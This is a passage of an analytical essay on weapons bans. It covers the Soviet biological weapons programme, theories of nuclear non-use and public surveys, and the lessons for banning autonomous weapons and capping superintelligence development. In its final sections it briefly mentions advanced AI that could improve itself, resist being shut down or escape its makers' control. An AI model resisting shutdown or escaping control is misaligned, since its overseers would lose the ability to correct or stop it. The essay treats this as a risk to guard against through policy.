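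In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet programme had existed and issued a decree to end it. He also acknowledged that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. That September Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military institutes. The US State Department (2025) calls Russia's acknowledgement incomplete.

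An accident and two defectors exposed the programme, and the treaty's own procedures contributed very little. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard, the norm survived fairly well, since other governments treated the programme as a breach and no state left the convention. The United States also did not restart its own programme, so the punishment in kind that the model relies on never came, even after the violation was public.

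Iraq also had a biological programme in the 1980s, after signing the convention but before ratifying it. UN inspectors gained sweeping powers there after the 1991 war but still needed four years to get Iraq to admit it had made the weapons. Inspectors can evidently uncover such a programme, but those in Iraq had far more access than most governments would accept.

### Accusations and talks in 2026

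According to the State Department's report, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and still has an offensive one. The report points to expensive renovations at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, and to annual Russian declarations that always report "nothing new to declare". It also finds North Korea in violation and raises concerns about China and Iran. The department admits it has trouble telling prohibited work from legitimate medical research in Iran.

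These are one government's judgements, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, which did not exist. An earlier US compliance report, covering 2002 and 2003, accused more countries of breaking this convention than of breaking any other treaty, according to Arms Control Today. It named Cuba and Syria as well as the four countries in the latest edition.

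Journalists have added a few clues. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* links a closed island site to an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. In October 2026, Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over bioweapon research* reported a fatal case that prompted new suspicions. Both reports show how much outsiders still depend on leaks and accidents, though neither proves that Russia is making biological weapons.

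Russia denies the charges and makes its own. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, praised the convention as the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, then accused other states of suspicious military biological work abroad, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Russia has made similar accusations against Ukraine for years. In 2022 it called a consultative meeting under the convention. According to the American reply in HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine*, the Russian delegation handed out its conclusions before the United States and Ukraine had begun their presentations. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, and only China voted with it. All of these governments accept that the ban is valid and argue about who is breaking it.

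In February 2026 five European governments accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs. The biological and chemical weapons conventions both cover toxins, and Giordano discusses the case in a paper on the biological convention (Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*). But Stricker (2026) recommends inspections and penalties under the chemical convention, which has an organisation that can carry them out.

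Governments spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol for the biological convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and expose defence and commercial secrets. A new working group now has verification among its seven topics, but procedural disputes kept it from adopting a substantive report at the end of 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. After the group's August 2026 session, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported progress on a body to review new science, but the group had only five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a conference in 2027. An agreement on inspections looks unlikely in that time.

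### What the secrecy proves

People who hold the stigma view can reply that the Soviet programme's secrecy supports them. If Soviet leaders had seen no shame in the weapons, they could have refused to sign the convention, or left it with three months' notice. Instead they hid the programme behind an elaborate civilian front, even though a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Russia publicises its new nuclear missiles but has never boasted about a biological weapon.

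The reply is partly right, because the Soviet government clearly expected to lose standing if anyone found out. But armed forces hide many weapons that nobody considers shameful, and the Soviet Union was secretive about nearly everything military. The United States put up its building with false windows before it had joined any ban on biological weapons. Soviet leaders also had a good strategic reason for secrecy, since the Americans might have restarted their own programme if they had found out. Either shame or fear of retaliation could explain the secrecy, so it cannot show which one motivated Soviet leaders. At most it shows that the stigma influenced what they were willing to admit, since they went on making the weapons.

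The secrecy may have helped limit the spread of biological weapons, because a government cannot openly sell a weapon it denies having or encourage its allies to copy it. It may also help explain why no large-scale use in war has been confirmed since Japan's attacks in China during the Second World War, though nuclear deterrence and the danger of infecting one's own side could explain that too.

The secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons program seriously harmed mutual security. American satellites could see the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, but satellite photographs could not show what a vaccine factory was for. A government that expects condemnation for breaking a rule has an extra reason to hide the violation, which gives its rival less chance to respond. Moral stigma can therefore weaken the strategic reason to comply with a ban, unless inspectors can find what the violator is hiding.

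The usefulness view also does not easily explain this case. Both superpowers had enormous nuclear arsenals as a substitute, yet the United States gave up its biological weapons and the Soviet Union built more. Part of the explanation may be that stigma could influence the American president through public debate, which was not possible in the Soviet Union. Meselson could call thirty journalists and argue with weapons developers in public, while a Soviet biologist who tried the same thing would have gone to prison.

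Soviet records might show whether the leaders worried more about disgrace or American retaliation, or whether they worried about neither. Historians are unlikely to see many of them soon, because Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme.

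## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nine states now have them and some have lost wars. None of the nine has accepted a treaty that bans all use, so their restraint is a tacit prohibition. It had lasted 81 years by December 2026. Compliance is easy to confirm, because nobody could hide a nuclear attack the way the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons.

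People disagree much more about the reason. Supporters of the stigma view and supporters of the mutual-security view both treat nuclear non-use as their best case, and each view can explain most of the record.

### Tannenwald's case for a taboo

Nina Tannenwald gives the fullest version of the stigma argument in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She concentrates on American wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. These enemies could not retaliate in kind, so something else must have restrained American leaders. Tannenwald thinks it was a moral rule that worked through leaders' consciences and through opinion at home and abroad.

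American records contain plenty of evidence about opinion abroad. During the Korean War, one official wrote that atomic bombing might achieve the same military results as ordinary bombing, but "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different". Goddard and Larkin (2025) quote this in *Nuclear Shibboleths* as a sign that people already saw nuclear weapons as a separate category. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" around atomic weapons. This may be Tannenwald's best evidence, because both men wanted more freedom to use the weapons and had no reason to invent an obstacle.

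Even a leading critic, Schwartz (2024), accepts in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* that foreign reactions were a major constraint on the United States during the Cold War. Dulles thought that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". When officials discussed helping the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, one predicted a "great hue and cry" in the parliaments of friendly countries. Schwartz also cites the historian Matthew Jones, who found that officials worried about seeming racist if they used the bomb on Asians again.

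These records are good evidence of a stigma but weaker evidence of a taboo, because officials repeatedly considered using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald and Price have themselves written that such taboos only sometimes become so strong that nobody thinks of breaking them.

Officials also had other reasons to hold back. In 1966 a group of scientists including the physicist Freeman Dyson studied whether small nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam. They warned that most of Asia would condemn the United States and that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. They also thought the bombs would achieve little against scattered troops in forests, and that American bases would make excellent targets if the other side obtained similar weapons. Their report supports all three views. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff look at nuclear options against Iraq. He recalled in his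 memoirs that seriously damaging one armoured division in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small weapons.

### Deterrence and the tradition of non-use

Deterrence easily explains restraint between nuclear-armed rivals, since a leader who attacked first could expect to lose cities in return. It may also explain some of Tannenwald's cases, because North Korea and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed patron in the Soviet Union. The Falklands War of 1982 is a better test of moral stigma, because Britain's opponent, Argentina, had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed patron. Britain did not use its nuclear weapons, but it won without them, so it gave up very little by holding back.

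A third group of scholars thinks "taboo" is too strong a word and deterrence too narrow an explanation. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, describe a *tradition*. Leaders have got used to treating nuclear weapons differently from other weapons, and they expect that using one would damage their reputation and set a dangerous precedent. Suppose the United States had dropped a small nuclear bomb on a remote cave in Afghanistan in 2001. Nobody there could have retaliated, but the next government that wanted to destroy a cave or bunker could have cited the American example, possibly to justify a strike the United States opposed.

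Schelling similarly thought that nuclear weapons were different from other weapons largely because everyone believed they were, and that this shared belief made a rule against using any of them clear.

The explanations differ most about what would happen if nuclear use carried little risk. An example would be using a cheap bomb, accurate enough to kill few civilians, against an enemy with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed allies.

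| Explanation | Why governments hold back now | What they would do with the new bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | They think any nuclear use is wrong | Still hold back, even if no other weapon would work |
| Tradition | They fear for their reputation and the precedent | Usually hold back, but perhaps make an exception in an emergency |
| Deterrence | They fear retaliation | Use it whenever it gives them an advantage |
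| Usefulness | Other weapons do the job | Use it only where other weapons would fail |

### Asking the public

Researchers cannot experiment on governments, so they have described hypothetical situations to ordinary people. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. The nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success in every version, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on which version a person read. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the odds were equal, rising to about half when the conventional strike had a 45 percent chance.

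Most people therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many set it aside when a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed. Press and colleagues conclude that military usefulness largely determined people's answers. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to fear mainly that other states would follow the precedent and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fear fits a tradition of non-use better than a taboo.

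In 2015 Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* posed a much harder moral choice. Respondents read about a war that Iran had started. The United States could either continue a ground invasion in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender, killing about 100,000 civilians. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later debate about the study, Sagan and Valentino report that 56 percent preferred the nuclear strike. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, almost half of another group still preferred it when the bomb would kill 2 million civilians, and 59 percent of that group said they would approve afterwards.

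Polls about the past had been more reassuring. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports a 2015 poll in which 28.5 percent of Americans supported Truman's decision to drop both bombs on Japan, while 31.6 percent would have preferred a demonstration. People may find it easier to condemn a bombing when no American soldiers' lives depend on their answer. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the public's support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

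Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery challenged this conclusion in 2020. They repeated the Iran survey but also asked some people about ethics and the laws of war. They found that rules against attacking civilians had "a significant constraining effect" on opinion, though if the rules matter only when people are reminded of them, the taboo is weak. They also objected that the original survey offered only a nuclear strike or a costly invasion, when a real president would have other options. This is a fair criticism, although war can also narrow a president's options.

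### Who drops the bomb, and how many soldiers it saves

Schwartz ran four more surveys in 2021, three in the United States and one in India, with roughly 650 to 900 people in each. He varied which country made the attack. In one American survey, the target was an Islamic State laboratory working on nuclear weapons, and the strike accidentally killed 1,000 civilians. About 54 percent of respondents approved if the attacker was the United States or France, compared with about 44 percent if it was Pakistan and about 40 percent if it was Russia.

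The Indian results were similar. About 56 percent of respondents approved of an Indian strike and almost as many approved of an American one, but significantly fewer approved of a Pakistani one. Across the surveys, 37 to 54 percent of people supported nuclear use even when another country carried out the strike.

If these answers are a good guide, Dulles may have been wrong to think that the United States would lose its allies if it used the bomb. They contradict the prediction Schwartz made before he saw any data, that people would judge an ally more harshly than their own government. But each version of the laboratory survey went to only about 200 people, so he could easily have missed a real gap of several points between France and the United States.

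Schwartz also repeated the Iran scenario and added the option of bringing the soldiers home, partly in response to Carpenter and Montgomery. Only about a third of respondents preferred a nuclear strike to withdrawal. Yet about 54 percent said they would approve if the United States carried out the strike anyway. Many people who would not choose a nuclear attack would apparently accept one their president ordered.

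For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024, with about equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Respondents read about a war that the United States would win with or without a nuclear strike, but a strike would end it sooner and save the American soldiers who would otherwise die. The researchers varied the number of soldiers at risk.

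| Survey | Alternative to the nuclear strike | Civilians the strike would kill | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino, 2015 | Invasion, with 20,000 soldiers killed | 100,000 | 56% |
| Sagan and Valentino, 2015 | Invasion, with 20,000 soldiers killed | 2 million | Almost half |
| Schwartz, 2021 | Continued ground war | 100,000 | 40% |
| Schwartz, 2021 | Withdrawal | 100,000 | About a third |
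| Slovic and colleagues, 2024 | Ground war, with no figure for soldiers killed | 100,000 | 14% |
| Slovic and colleagues, 2024 | Ground war, with 40,000 soldiers killed | 100,000 | 50% |
| Slovic and colleagues, 2024 | Ground war, with 40,000 soldiers killed | 2 million | 36% |

Support for a nuclear strike depended much more on American deaths than on Iranian ones. More than a fifth of people preferred a strike even when it would save only 100 American soldiers, and in that case they hardly distinguished between 100,000 and 2 million Iranian deaths. Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to *psychic numbing*, the tendency to feel little more about a huge number of deaths than about a smaller one.

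They also asked about eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty. People who held five or more of them were almost five times as likely to choose the nuclear strike as people who held none or one. These attitudes explained most of the difference between Republicans and Democrats. Women supported the strikes more than men did whenever the article stated how many soldiers were at risk, and less when it did not.

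Support for using nuclear weapons seems to have fallen since 2015. Schwartz suggests that the norm against using them may have become somewhat stronger, but the decline is uncertain because the researchers recruited participants in different ways.

A better way to isolate the stigma of nuclear weapons is to compare them with conventional weapons that do the same damage. In Sagan and Valentino's survey, 67 percent backed a conventional attack that killed 100,000 Iranians, and 56 percent backed a nuclear attack that killed as many. In Schwartz's last survey, 73 percent approved of a conventional American strike on the laboratory and 63 percent approved of a nuclear one. Support was therefore about ten points lower for the nuclear attack in both surveys, which is a real but fairly weak stigma. Russians may feel it more strongly. Goddard and Larkin cite a survey by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco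 in which Russian respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty area.

### Whether the public's views restrain leaders

Schwartz gives two reasons for surveying ordinary people, even though they do not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. First, leaders care what voters think. In one experiment, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when they read that the public supported it. Second, leaders and voters tend to react alike. A review of 162 pairs of experiments found that new information moved both groups in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time.

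The second reason is weaker than it seems. Suppose that higher American losses raise support for a nuclear strike from 30 to 50 percent among voters and from 2 to 4 percent among senior officials. Support has risen in both groups, but nearly all the officials are still opposed. Tannenwald has called the taboo "increasingly an elite phenomenon". Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players, drawn from the policy elite, worried about retaliation and "world revulsion".

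Leaders may also misjudge the public. A president who believes that voters and allies would be horrified by a nuclear strike can be restrained by that belief even if a survey would not confirm it. Schwartz accepts this but warns that the restraint might not last, because leaders who see results like his could conclude that they have less to fear.

One real decision closely resembled the scenario in *Atomic Aversion*. In June 2025 the United States used conventional bombs to attack Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain, although Iran had no nuclear weapons and experts doubted that even the largest conventional bombs could reach the plant. Many survey respondents would have chosen the nuclear option at such odds, so the people in charge were apparently more cautious than the public. However, their reasons are not yet on record, and unlike the respondents, they could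 bomb the site again if the first attack failed.

An average can also be misleading when one person makes the decision. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, so the views of the most punitive tenth of the population matter a great deal if the president shares them. Schwartz therefore wants the vice president to approve any first strike and the attorney general to certify that it is legal.

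### What precise weapons would change

Goddard and Larkin argue that researchers have tested "rational" explanations of non-use against "moral" ones without noticing that some explanations within each group conflict with one another.

Deterrence depends on how much damage retaliation would do and on its credibility, meaning how likely it seems that the other side would really retaliate. Threatening more damage can make a threat less credible. In the 1950s Eisenhower threatened massive retaliation, but critics doubted that he would risk American cities over a minor attack. A threat to use one small bomb is easier to believe, but less frightening.

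The difference matters because nuclear weapons are becoming more accurate. A standard American land-based missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead, while the B61-12, a newer guided bomb, can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with the older missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. They stress that fire and radiation are unpredictable, and that any nuclear weapon would be terrible in a city.

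Precise nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely if fear of massive destruction has prevented it, because an attacker may expect limited damage and retaliation. But they make it less likely if credible threats have prevented it, because enemies will take threats to use them more seriously. On moral grounds, someone who thinks all nuclear weapons are taboo will reject even a small one, but someone who objects mainly to killing civilians might accept a bomb that kills very few.

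Goddard and Larkin also object that researchers treat moral rules as fixed barriers and measure only their strength. In practice, people argue about which rule applies. An official who wants to use a precise nuclear weapon can appeal to self-defence and the protection of civilians, as supporters of drone strikes did when they weakened the old rule against assassination. If such arguments succeed, governments might distinguish between precise and imprecise weapons instead of between nuclear and conventional ones. They would then lose the clear line that Schelling valued, and would argue after every use about whether the bomb was small enough.

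Slovic and colleagues provide some evidence that this could happen. They first asked one group about a strike that would kill 2 million people, and when they later added the option of one that would kill 100,000, overall support for a nuclear attack rose. When another group started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one made almost no difference. Some people seem to find a terrible option acceptable when they can compare it with a worse one, and a general who offers a president several sizes of bomb might unintentionally have the same effect.

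The idea that non-use depends on arguments is plausible but hard to test. Goddard and Larkin call the outcome "highly uncertain", so almost any result would fit their account. They suggest studying officials through surveys and war games. They also worry that surveys of the public could do harm by teaching people that precise nuclear weapons are humane and legal.

### Nuclear threats since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin has repeatedly hinted that he might use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 he widened the circumstances in which Russia says it might do so. Schwartz lists these threats, and Donald Trump's earlier threat of "fire and fury" against North Korea, among the reasons to worry that the restraints are weak, but Carpenter argued in 2025 that the nuclear taboo was stronger than ever.

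The war in Ukraine gives her some support. Russia has many small nuclear weapons and Ukraine has none, yet Russia did not use one when its forces retreated from Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022, or when Ukrainian troops occupied part of its Kursk region in 2024. The G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared in November 2022 that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". China, Russia's most important partner, also spoke against nuclear use that month.

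But deterrence can explain much of this too. In September 2022 the United States warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons, and Russian leaders had to consider a Western military response and the loss of Chinese support. A nuclear strike might also have achieved little against Ukrainian troops spread along a long front.

The rule against using nuclear weapons is stronger than the rule against threatening to use them. Putin's threats have clearly damaged the rule against threats. They are weaker evidence of damage to the rule against use, since nuclear threats frighten people because they regard nuclear use as exceptional. But Western governments took the threats seriously enough to delay sending some weapons to Ukraine, so they evidently did not trust a taboo on use to restrain Putin.

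Carpenter and Montgomery would not expect the nuclear taboo to be absolute. They compare it to the taboo on killing, which most people would break to save their own lives. The political scientist Harald Müller replies that a rule with exceptions is not a taboo. If Carpenter and Montgomery are right about the exception, the rule is weakest when a nuclear-armed government thinks it is about to fall, which is also when it would have the least to lose from retaliation. The war in Ukraine has not put Russia's government in that position, so the evidence shows that the rule against use survived its most serious test in decades, but not that it is "stronger than ever".

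### A ban without the nuclear powers

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn the unwritten rule against using them into a written ban that also covers possession. In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021. Its parties may not make, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for helping to achieve the treaty.

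Like the opponents of landmines, the campaigners stressed the victims and went ahead without the countries that had the weapons. They wanted to make nuclear weapons so disreputable that even keeping them as a deterrent would seem shameful. That aim went well beyond the existing tradition, which has allowed governments to hold thousands of warheads as long as they don't use them.

By late 2026 more than 70 states had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined, and neither had any member of NATO, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection. One party, South Africa, once built six nuclear bombs, but it dismantled them long before the treaty existed. All the parties can therefore comply without giving up any weapons, so their compliance is very weak evidence that stigma works.

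The campaigners could reply that they are trying to change opinion over decades, and that Price's theory of taboos would not predict quick results. Stigma might first affect banks that lend to weapons manufacturers, or voters in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands that host American bombs. So far there is little sign of stigma in government policy. Goddard and Larkin observe that practically all the nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. In 2025 Poland's president asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland, in the same month that Polish ministers recommended leaving the landmine treaty.

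The treaty also puts uneven pressure on the nuclear powers. Campaigners can organise freely in Britain, France and the United States, but hardly at all in Russia, China or North Korea. If the stigma grew only in democracies, it could lead them to disarm while their rivals stayed armed, the outcome that supporters of deterrence fear most.

Goddard and Larkin see a different risk. When ICAN condemns nuclear weapons as "the most destructive, inhumane and indiscriminate weapons ever created", supporters of precise weapons can answer that theirs are less destructive and more discriminate. In the 1980s, when American Catholic bishops denounced nuclear deterrence because it relied on mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that the United States had a moral duty to build more accurate weapons. Campaigners could avoid this problem by arguing that any nuclear use, however small,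 would make the next one easier. That argument is less emotive than one about burned cities, but even a government that cares only about its own safety could accept it.

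## What the record implies for limits on advanced AI

People who want to limit advanced AI use both of the old arguments about weapons. Some want to make the technology shameful, and others try to convince governments that building it would make every country less safe, including the first to build it. They seek two different limits. One is a ban on some *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The other is a cap on training the most capable AI systems, intended to prevent *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

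### Making AI shameful

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made an unusually direct case for stigma in 2023. He predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would provoke a moral backlash, which could slow research more than any regulation. The backlash would make a career in AI disreputable. Researchers would worry about what their families thought of them, and many would move to other kinds of software.

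By 2025 Miller was urging people who feared extinction to denounce those who lead, fund or work for the companies trying to build superintelligence, and to welcome back anyone who quit. Others in the same online debate shared his alarm but disagreed about the target. Some wanted to condemn the work rather than the person, since someone called evil has little reason to keep listening. One wanted to spare engineers who build things like self-driving cars, and Miller largely agreed. A safety researcher at OpenAI, who was among the people Miller hoped to shame, doubted the tactic would work and said comparisons with Nazis put him off talking at all.

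The disagreement matters because a stigma needs a target the public can recognise. If people become angry about fake pornography and lost jobs, they may demand rules about those things and ignore the training of more capable systems, which Miller thinks is more dangerous. His plan also relies on pressure in the United States, which he described in 2023 as the only significant developer of such systems. That is no longer true, and American campaigners have little influence over how Chinese families regard relatives who work in AI.

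Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, compares superintelligence with human cloning. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he says that cloning could have been very profitable, but scientists and the public found it disgusting, so it "got super stigmatized and eventually banned". The example suggests that stigma can stop a technology before anyone has built an industry on it. But defence ministries were not seeking cloned soldiers, who would take eighteen years to grow up, so the example is a less useful guide to what governments do when they think they need a technology for their defence.

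In October 2025 Tegmark's institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety, and only 5 percent supported unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show that, because people can want regulation and still want their country to win one.

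The signatories meant different things by signing. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines "immoral", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

### Persuading rivals that nobody would win

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence on national security grounds alone. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the race's supporters' beliefs that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If they are right, it argues, a rival that saw the project coming would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers' survival if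 they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would hold enormous power over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to build advanced AI is a *trust dilemma*, in which each government would rather hold back if its rival does, and races only if it expects the rival to race. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player always gains by cheating.

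Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race between the two is worth 1. A government that holds back while its rival races gets 0, and one that races alone gets W. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth Wp + (1 − p). Restraint is therefore the better choice if

p ≥ 1/(11 − W)

| Value of racing alone (W) | How sure a government must be that its rival is holding back |
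|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent |
| 6 | 20 percent |
| 9 | 50 percent |
| 12 | No level of confidence is enough |

If W is 2, even fairly poor inspections would be enough, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification need not be perfect. But the result depends on the value leaders assign to W. If a president's advisers promise that the country would win the race and keep control of the system, the president may put W at 12, which turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

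In Katzke and Futerman's example of how a frightened government might reason, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad, so it builds. A treaty that cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent would reverse the decision without any change in the technology.

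Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on threats. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes deterrence through "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Fear of sabotage is supposed to keep any state from attempting such dominance. Deterrence requires less trust than a treaty, but rivals have to notice a dangerous project in time and agree roughly on what counts as one.

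*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a detailed example of a treaty that governments might sign. The draft caps the number of calculations used in training at 10²⁴, a level that leading companies passed several years ago. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building monitored by a new international agency. If sanctions and other measures failed, parties could sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, even in a country that had never signed. A party could leave on twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

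Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a similar arrangement led by the United States and China. They make verification central because the parties would not trust each other. They concede that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

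Two appeals to governments in 2026 relied on national self-interest. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower its security forces. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the same argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, and adds that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself or resist being shut down. If every government believed this argument, they would hardly need to inspect one another, because each would avoid building superintelligence out of self-interest. The proposals include inspectors because some governments may not believe it, or may stop believing it after a few years of progress in safety research.

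### Critics who expect a race anyway

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign a treaty, ignore it and catch up while American companies obey the law. They also think inspection is impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this argument. They want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, and to develop AI as fast as it can.

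Their alternative needs some of the same tools as a treaty. A government cannot keep chips from China without knowing where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that current controls leak badly. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Leaks would do more harm to a treaty, though, because it might then slow down only the country that obeys it, while leaky export controls can still slow a rival.

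The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a different objection. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could win a war, but the first country to build human-level or better AI might win everything. Each government would have reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival did. Both would know that the technology is dangerous but fear losing the race more, a situation the article calls the "suicide region".

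That argument dismisses the risk of extinction too quickly. The risk does not get smaller because a rival shares it, so a government cannot sensibly ignore it. Racing makes more sense if the government is convinced that its rival will race regardless, because holding back would then remove only part of the danger. Katzke and Futerman would agree, since both sides can also get stuck racing in a trust dilemma. They disagree with the critics mainly about whether Washington and Beijing could still convince each other to stop.

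### Five questions from the older bans

The older bans suggest five questions to ask about any new limit.

| Question | Evidence from older bans | Ban on some autonomous weapons | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How useful is the technology? | Five states left the landmine ban when they feared a war | Very, and armies are already adopting it | Perhaps decisive, if anyone can control it |
| Is there a clear line? | "No gas" has outlasted most limits on numbers | Only for narrow types of weapon | A number, which goes out of date |
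| Can others see a violation? | The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for years | Rarely | Large data centres yes, their work no |
| Can the victim respond? | Armies have mostly gassed people who could not | Yes | Before the system is finished, but perhaps not afterwards |
| Would one violation be final? | The ban on gas has recovered from several | No | Possibly |

Stigma and mutual security both work better when the technology is easy to give up and it is clear what the ban prohibits. Mutual security also requires that others can detect violations and respond to them. Stigma can work without retaliation, but it has often needed time to recover after someone broke the rule, so whether a violation would leave time to recover matters for both.

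### A ban on some autonomous weapons

Armies have a practical reason to want autonomous weapons. Many attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, which the enemy can jam, but a drone that can finish the attack alone is still dangerous without the link. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and campaigners say armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

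The line is also hard to draw because autonomy is a capability rather than a type of weapon. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few people object to them. A software update could let a drone attack without the human approval it needed the day before, and an enemy who examined the wreckage would probably not be able to tell which version had attacked him. Even a rule that a human must approve every strike is hard to define, since an operator who approves a target every twenty seconds exercises little judgment.

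Rosert and Sauer, in the study that also described the blinding-laser campaign, warn activists against relying too heavily on earlier successful campaigns. Opponents of landmines argued that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Opponents of autonomous weapons have often made the same argument, but software may become better than human soldiers at telling the two apart, and the argument would then favour the weapons. The laser campaign is also a poor model because governments could define the banned laser fairly precisely, which is harder to do for autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer would rather stress human dignity, arguing that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control.

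Campaigners now use both kinds of argument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns about the danger to civilians, while ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) stresses "meaningful human control over the use of force". The dignity argument has the advantage that improvements in software cannot refute it. But soldiers may reasonably ask why it is more dignified to be killed by an artillery shell, fired by someone who did not see them, than by an autonomous weapon.

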